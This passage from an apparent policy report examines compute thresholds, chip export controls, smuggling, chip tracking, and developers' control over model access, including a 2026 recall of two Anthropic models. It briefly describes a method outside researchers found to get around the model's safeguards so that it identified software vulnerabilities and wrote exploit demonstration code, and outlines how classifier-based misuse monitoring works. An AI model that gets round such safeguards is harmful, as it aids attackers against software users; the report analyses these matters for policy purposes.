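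Nesov's calculation is more favorable to the threshold. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that improvements discovered since then have cut the computation needed to match it by a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. On that view, the strongest capabilities of late 2026 remain above the American threshold, but at a sixfold yearly gain they would stay there only for a matter of months.

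Compute also matters a great deal for research, even where it matters less for any single training run. McCandlish made this point in the same statement that played down the 10^26 figure. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips, so a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. AI assistance has removed much of that delay, but as Brinsa observes, an experiment that now takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run.

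Under the threshold laws, a model's total includes none of this research compute unless it went into the model itself. A company could run ten thousand small experiments, use what it learned to train an excellent model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and report only that last figure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict all the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, and would treat the final training run like any other such use. The simplest definition of that work would include everything an AI company does, which would be easy to apply but would also restrict safety research and service to customers. They choose a narrower definition and accept that it will sometimes count harmless work, because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up progress.

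## Is large-scale computing power still scarce and visible enough to control?

In late 2026, compute is still scarce for anyone who wants to match the largest American clusters, but not for someone who only wants to perform 10^26 operations. Governments also see less of it than advocates of export controls assumed.

### Why chips looked easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with a developer's other inputs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a physical chip, while anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable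 because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

The argument that computing power is scarce and visible enough to control was always about building models. Sastry and colleagues rated a finished model as hard to detect because one copy runs on relatively little hardware and its owner can pass it to others.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud

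The supply chain starts with lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy them, so it has to expose the same layer several times on older machines. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, treats this limit as China's hardest problem in chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that ASML still sells older equipment in China and expects the country to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

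Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Despite this concentration, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, CSIS reports.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips mounted beside it. Without this memory, the processor sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. Two South Korean companies and one American company have long made nearly all of the supply. Epoch AI considers this memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production and doubts that Chinese manufacturers can remove that bottleneck by 2030.

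The supply of the processors themselves, called accelerators, is the only step where concentration has clearly fallen. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google now has its own accelerators, supplied by Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. (Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak speeds.) Since Broadcom is also American, the change makes little difference to American export controls.

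Most of the finished chips go to a small number of owners in one country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to an essay on rented computing, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

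So the chain remains about as concentrated as it was in 2024, but much more comes out of the end of it. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. With H100s at half their peak speed, as before, a developer that wants to finish 10^26 operations in 100 days needs

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 23,000 chips.

A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents could support more than 800 training runs at the American states' threshold at once. If a control misses one chip in a thousand, the missed chips are about enough for one such run.

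### What the export controls assume, and how they changed

Besides scarcity and visibility, the controls long depended on the assumption that whoever has the chips also uses them. Cloud computing made that assumption false, and the United States did not fully respond until November 2026.

Washington restricted exports to China of all chips above certain performance limits in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, first the H800 and then, after the tighter rules covered the H800, the H20. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20. The government lifted the restriction in July, and in August it licensed sales by Nvidia and AMD in exchange for 15% of the revenue, as Reason (2025) reported. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

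In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. The implementing rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), allows case-by-case licences on several conditions. A chipmaker may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, the recipient must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026.

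Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But in July a Commerce official told Congress that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. The policy's most permissive period is therefore weak evidence of what large legal sales would do.

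Confusion about licence requirements may have been a more important gap. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Quartz (2026) described the possibility that some Chinese companies then bought Nvidia's best chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such subsidiaries had needed licences since November 2023, wherever they were. If sellers misunderstood this for a year, the control failed through poor communication rather than smuggling.

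The November 2026 rule, whose trigger for remote access is about 750 H100s, makes the exporter responsible for finding out who uses the chips. According to Holland & Knight, the government will presume that the exporter knew about any Chinese use if a foreign data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. At the fabrication step, it requires a licence when a chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status, which should make it harder to use a front company to get chips made at TSMC.

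Congress may add to the export controls through three bills that are not yet law. According to Eastland, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include them in the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would further restrict chipmaking tools and require foreign toolmakers to seek American permission to service restricted machines. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

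### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough public estimate of chip smuggling, combines two calculations. The first starts with the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels by the end of 2025. It discounts that figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each handles, giving a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

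The agreement between the two calculations offers limited reassurance, because both rely on some of the same journalism and probably count some of the same chips. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the listed diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The largest uncertainty is the detection rate, for which Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

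Trade statistics offer a rough check that does not depend on informants. Epoch AI found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

At 23,000 chips per run, even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents could support a dozen simultaneous 100-day runs at the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. The median estimate could support 28. These numbers are upper limits, because smuggled chips are spread across many buyers and places. One vendor told reporters that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

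Rented computing is harder to estimate than smuggling. Renting was generally legal until November, so there are no indictments to draw on, and cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The essay on rented computing gives only a lower and an upper bound, and the upper bound is 13 times the lower.

| Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production, to the end of 2025 | about 1.2 million (implied by other figures) | Epoch AI |
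| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Possibly rented from cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |
| All sources, including some Western cloud access | about 2.7 million | ChinaTalk |

The last figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* A second analyst there estimated demand by adding up the work that Chinese AI companies seem to do, and reached 2.8 million. That analyst warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because much of the infrastructure is opaque. American officials may hold better figures in secret. On the public evidence, though, computing power has lost more of its visibility than its scarcity. Outsiders can estimate that China has roughly a tenth of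 the world's AI compute, but not how much more it borrows, even to within a factor of ten.

China still produces little AI compute of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of all American production. Huawei's most powerful chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

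Revenue forecasts are more optimistic. Huawei expects to sell $12 billion worth of AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Futurum reports even faster growth and thinks China's processor industry could become self-sustaining by 2027 or 2028. Even so, Huawei can come to dominate its home market, where Nvidia is largely absent, and still fall further behind in total computing power.

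### What DeepSeek proved

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models. It became the most famous test case for the chip export controls, and critics of the controls took it as proof that they did not work. Reason magazine, for example, wrote that DeepSeek had used less advanced chips to get comparable results at lower cost.

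The company's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, describes a training run of about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation,

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek's training run used a third of the computing power specified in the European threshold and a thirtieth of that in the American one. The run is therefore better evidence about thresholds and efficient methods than about smuggling. It also reveals little about what developers can do under strict controls, because it used H800 chips, which were only slightly weaker than the H100 and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

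A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, DeepSeek's success is evidence that the controls were poorly enforced, but it also shows that American chips were still worth the trouble of getting.

Later events favor the defenders of the controls more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed its next model, and that Western hardware still produced most of the text its models generated for users. Other Chinese laboratories also used the chips they could get. Tencent reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, according to a congressional letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to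 China*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, took about as many operations to train as V3, judging by its published size and training data.

### Getting there first and getting there later

Arguments about export controls often conflate the claim that compute limits who can reach a new capability first with the claim that it limits who can reach the same capability later or use a model that someone else has trained. The first claim has held up much better.

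Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. To match a training run that used all of Colossus 2, a developer using all of Horinger would need about 14 times as long or far better methods. The smaller capacity would also limit the developer's research, because experiments need chips too.

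It is a delay, though, and its length depends on how quickly efficiency improves. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the estimate discussed earlier, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute can match today's best model in about 18 months. At threefold a year, the wait is about 29 months. This assumes that the follower learns of the improvements as they happen, which laboratories try to prevent. The leader also keeps improving its models, so the follower may never catch up. A permanent lag of 18 months could be a great success for someone worried about military rivalry, while for someone worried that a model could help build a biological weapon, it gives 18 months to prepare.

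Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, occupies about 500 gigabytes. One ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model with some room for the user's text. The trigger in the November rule is nearly a hundred times larger than that server. No chip control can plausibly stop a determined group from running one copy of a model whose parameters it already has.

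Serving a model to millions of people, by contrast, takes a great many chips. Sastry and colleagues noted that serving all of a model's users generally takes several times as much compute as training it. A chip shortage can therefore hold back a country's AI industry, or limit how many AI agents it can use for research, without preventing anyone from obtaining the capability itself.

### Defenders and critics

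Chris McGuire, a former US official and one of the best-known defenders of the controls, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Washington should keep them because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. The Hudson Institute adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of too little compute. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want a longer American lead because it would give the United States time to manage the risks of automated AI research and more leverage in negotiations with China.

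The main criticism is that denying China chips pushes it to make its own. Trump administration officials seem to have accepted a version of this argument when they allowed H200 sales to China, hoping that access to a slightly older chip would slow the country's progress toward self-sufficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia has long made a commercial version of the argument. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the company called the AI Diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that the rule would squander America's advantage.

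Huawei's rising sales support the critics, since export controls gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But when the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in 2025, the Chinese government limited imports. That suggests it wants domestic chips whether or not American ones are for sale, in which case selling China more American chips would do little to slow its chip programme. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory also hinder that programme directly, unlike controls on finished chips. The critics are right that pressure encouraged investment, but that investment has so far produced only a small fraction of the chips China wants.

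John Moolenaar, who chairs the House panel on China, has proposed a compromise in which export rules would permit chips slightly more advanced than those China can make in quantity, instead of setting fixed performance limits. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese laboratories much that they could not get at home. The limit would change with Chinese production, but only if the government could measure that production accurately.

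### Training spread over several sites

In ordinary training, groups of chips process different batches of text and combine their results after every step. That requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips together in one enormous building, which is easy to notice. Newer methods let each site train independently for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others.

If each site has to send 200 gigabytes per exchange (100 billion parameters at two bytes each) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, each exchange takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging after every step leaves the chips idle 94% of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the idle time to about 3%, but the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model somewhat worse.

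Large companies already train frontier models across multiple sites. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models (2023) describes training the largest one in several data centres, and outside estimates put that run at about 5 × 10^25 operations, among the largest of its time. Google owned the buildings and the fast network between them, so spreading out the run did little to hide it.

Training runs over the public internet have been much smaller. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the American threshold. Even if such runs have grown a hundredfold since then, they would still be below the European threshold. For now, a developer could much more plausibly reach the frontier with a few large undeclared sites than with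 a hidden network of small ones.

Whether a rule still covers a training run spread across several sites depends on how the rule is worded. Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters only if they were within a single data centre and could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (2024) that distributed training could escape such a rule, since two linked sites of 60,000 chips would each fall short. The laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem because they count a model's operations wherever they take place. Under those laws, spreading out a run only makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the developer doesn't declare it.

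The November export rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, even if the link is only digital, so a cloud company cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips among its own buildings (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). The rule is harder to apply to a customer that rents from unconnected companies. Ten rentals of 700 H100s would each stay under the threshold, but together, at half their peak speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in 11 months. The customer's own software arguably links the sites, but no single provider would see the whole arrangement.

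### What hardware can verify

Chips could, in principle, report on themselves. The simplest proposal is a location check, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance:

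maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. Its later announcement largely settles whether tracking is possible. On 30 November, the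 company said that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors' locations for government audits, as Eastland reports.

The usefulness of tracking AI chips is still uncertain. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, found that signal-based checks backed by physical inspections were the best method available, at a feasible but significant cost. The checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. The study also suggested that advocates had paid too little attention to the shortcomings. A chip that stops responding may be in China, broken or in storage, and only an inspector can find out which. People who already hold smuggled chips have no reason to let them respond.

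The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose the method, and one option is periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, and that the bill allows up to a year before chips need any mechanism. The bill also would not require chips that can be switched off remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches. A government that traced a stolen chip to Shenzhen would therefore have no technical means of stopping it.

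Regulators also cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it or what for. A chip at the location listed on its export licence may be training a model for a customer in another country. To detect this, a regulator needs cloud companies' records of who rents what. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and judged that billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use were already usable. Software that analyses power and network activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to deceive it. Its accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

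Threshold laws would benefit most from a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations, since regulators now depend on developers' own figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips also stop when they reach a permitted total, though it does not assume that the technology is ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software may be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By that estimate, if chip companies started now, the meters would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

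## Can developers still decide who uses their models?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still cut off every user within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Blocking some users while allowing others is much harder, and a developer has no control over models that other companies have trained on its model's answers. Chip controls don't make up for this, because one ordinary server can run a trained model.

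### Duties that need controlled access

Publishing a model's weights weakens five duties found in frontier AI rules or in proposals to extend them.

| Duty | What a developer can do under controlled access | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Scan requests and answers, keep logs, review suspicious accounts | News reports, and logs from any companies that host the model |
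| Withdrawal | Stop serving the model to everyone | Remove the official download, while existing copies remain |
| Shutdown | Stop every running copy, unless someone has stolen the weights | Stop only its own copies |
| Staged release | Start with a few partners and add more after testing | Delay publication, which is then irreversible |
| Customer checks | Refuse or limit customers by identity, organisation or purpose | Licence terms, which users can ignore |

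Monitoring is the most technical of these. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a system in which smaller AI models called classifiers check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the main model writes its answer. If they flag a serious case, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI may then review the account's other conversations, because an attacker and a security professional often ask the same question. All of this runs on OpenAI's servers, whereas someone running a private copy of an open-weight model can leave the monitoring out.

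Legislators have noticed that a shutdown duty can apply only to copies the developer runs. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control". The final Act left out this requirement, and the state's advisers now want developers to prove they can shut down such a model, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

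### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

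Better software would have solved only part of the problem. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for these services with an email address, that commercial software easily disguises a user's location, and that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner. The government avoided this problem when it first relaxed the order, by listing approved organisations instead of checking individuals. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reported that approved American organisations could use Mythos again from 26 June, and that the government's letter also covered their foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

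The two sides disagreed about whether the model had been dangerous. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory known for open-weight models.

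Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the government's complete control over access to Fable for 19 days gave it almost no control over access to the abilities that had worried it. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to bypass the safeguards, yet it was another company's researchers who found the method that caused the recall, by looking for a way to bypass them. Anthropic afterwards trained a new classifier, which it says blocks that method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

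The government's legal power to give the order is less clear. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit for these rules, but a customer who uses Fable never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that a customer who asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because the rules exempt ordinary compiled software, which a patient programmer can reverse-engineer in much the same way. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests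 that its members did not think existing law covered it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government took a gentler approach to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing it to the government for about a month when, at the government's request, it began a limited preview on 26 June. Around 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the government agreed to a wider release after the Commerce Department's testing centre ran further tests and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

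Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a report in The Information that Hashim quotes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Hashim calls the result a de facto licensing regime, although the executive order behind it is voluntary. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

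The assumption that developers can control access held in this case. A developer can check 20 companies and admit more once the test results are in. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and a developer cannot check that many people in the same way. Rules that rely on customer checks are therefore most realistic for the most dangerous version of a model, which a developer can reserve for a short list of organisations, and least realistic for the consumer version.

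### Open-weight models and the months between

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can repeat what Anthropic did in June. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Since the best open-weight models now come from China, the longer figure may be the better guide. Neither average covers the models of the past year, and if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR found, the same lag in months now represents more progress than it did before.

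The lag also varies by task. In Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report, the lag was zero for the behaviour that led to the recall. The company maintains that Mythos is far ahead of other models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the comparison in the Amazon report did not test those stronger abilities. In remarks to CNBC quoted by Slashdot, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, expressed alarm at reports that a Chinese open-weight model could match leading American ones on some cybersecurity tasks.

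If an equivalent open-weight model appears seven months after a closed one, withholding the closed model delays wide access to its abilities by seven months at most. That is plenty for a two-week preview like GPT-5.6's, and it may be enough for software companies to fix the flaws a new model finds, if they start at once. It is far too short for a rule that assumes a developer will keep managing a capability for years.

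American companies already use Chinese open-weight models in their products. In April 2026, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, of the House panel on China, began an inquiry by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and its chief executive has called the model "fast and cheap", according to the letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A letter to DoorDash followed in July.

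The House chairmen's report, published on 20 November, found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they cost little, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Their examples are better evidence of why companies switch than of how many have switched. Still, a ban on using the models in federal contract work would remain enforceable after the weights are public, because it applies to the customer and does not need the developer's cooperation.

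China could also restrict the release of open models itself. Some Chinese companies already withhold the weights of their best models for commercial reasons. Alibaba, for example, has published many Qwen models but kept the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max, when it launched that model in September 2025. In the same month, Chinese regulators' *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* listed the misuse of open models among the risks of AI but did not forbid their release. China's list of export-controlled technologies has included some AI since 2020 and could be extended to model weights. Such a restriction would lengthen the lag for everyone who depends on Chinese releases, but it would not affect copies already in circulation.

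### Stolen weights

A developer can also lose control of a model through theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the results of years of research and the training run, without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers.

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had legitimate access. In March 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on the public internet about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Neither was a frontier model, but both leaks show the risk of any staged release in which partners receive the weights. GPT-5.6's preview partners, by contrast, could use the model only through OpenAI's servers.

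*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security against them. It concluded that no company could yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have since tightened their defences. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A 500-gigabyte model would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than seven minutes. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take more than four and a half days, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

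A regulator may not find out when such defences fail. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model could therefore conclude that it had nothing to report under that clause until somebody got hurt. This omission is strange in a rule that assumes developers control access, because the theft itself makes that assumption false.

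### Models that learn from other models' answers

Through distillation, a company can copy some of another model's abilities without stealing its weights. The company collects the model's answers through ordinary-looking accounts and trains its own model on them.

The most detailed report from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its customer checks had failed on a large scale before the government asked it to sort users by nationality. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to the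 House panel on China that month, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to copy how its Gemini models reason. In April a White House memo described industrial-scale campaigns that worked through proxy accounts, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*.

These reports come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Of the 16 million exchanges, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain the quality of DeepSeek's models.

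There is good evidence that the technique works, though, from a case in which the developer needed no permission because it used its own model. When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73% on a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. For a small model, then, learning from a stronger model's answers took less computing power and worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

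The quantities involved are tiny by the standards of a compute threshold. Suppose that each of the 16 million answers contained 2,000 tokens. Together they would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek's V3 learned from. Training a model of V3's size on them would take

6 × 37 billion × 32 billion ≈ 7 × 10^21 operations,

which is about 1/1,400 of the European threshold. A failure of controlled access can therefore turn into a failure of the compute assumption as well, and New York has dropped its provision for distilled models.

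A distilled model can also be released with open weights, which lets other developers build on it. Cursor's Composer 2 model was reportedly built on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. If both reports are right, some of Claude's abilities may have passed through a Chinese model into a product that American programmers use every day. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that the chairmen worry such models lack the safeguards of the original. Under the state laws, Anthropic has no duties for Composer 2, and neither does Anysphere, Cursor's developer, unless it has itself used more than 10^26 operations.

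### Models that never leave the company

A model can do harm when access spreads too widely, but also while only its developer is using it. Rules that take effect at release can miss the second case. California's transparency report, for example, is due only at release. Most of the European Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and Recital 97 excludes purely internal uses that neither support a product or service for others nor affect people's rights.

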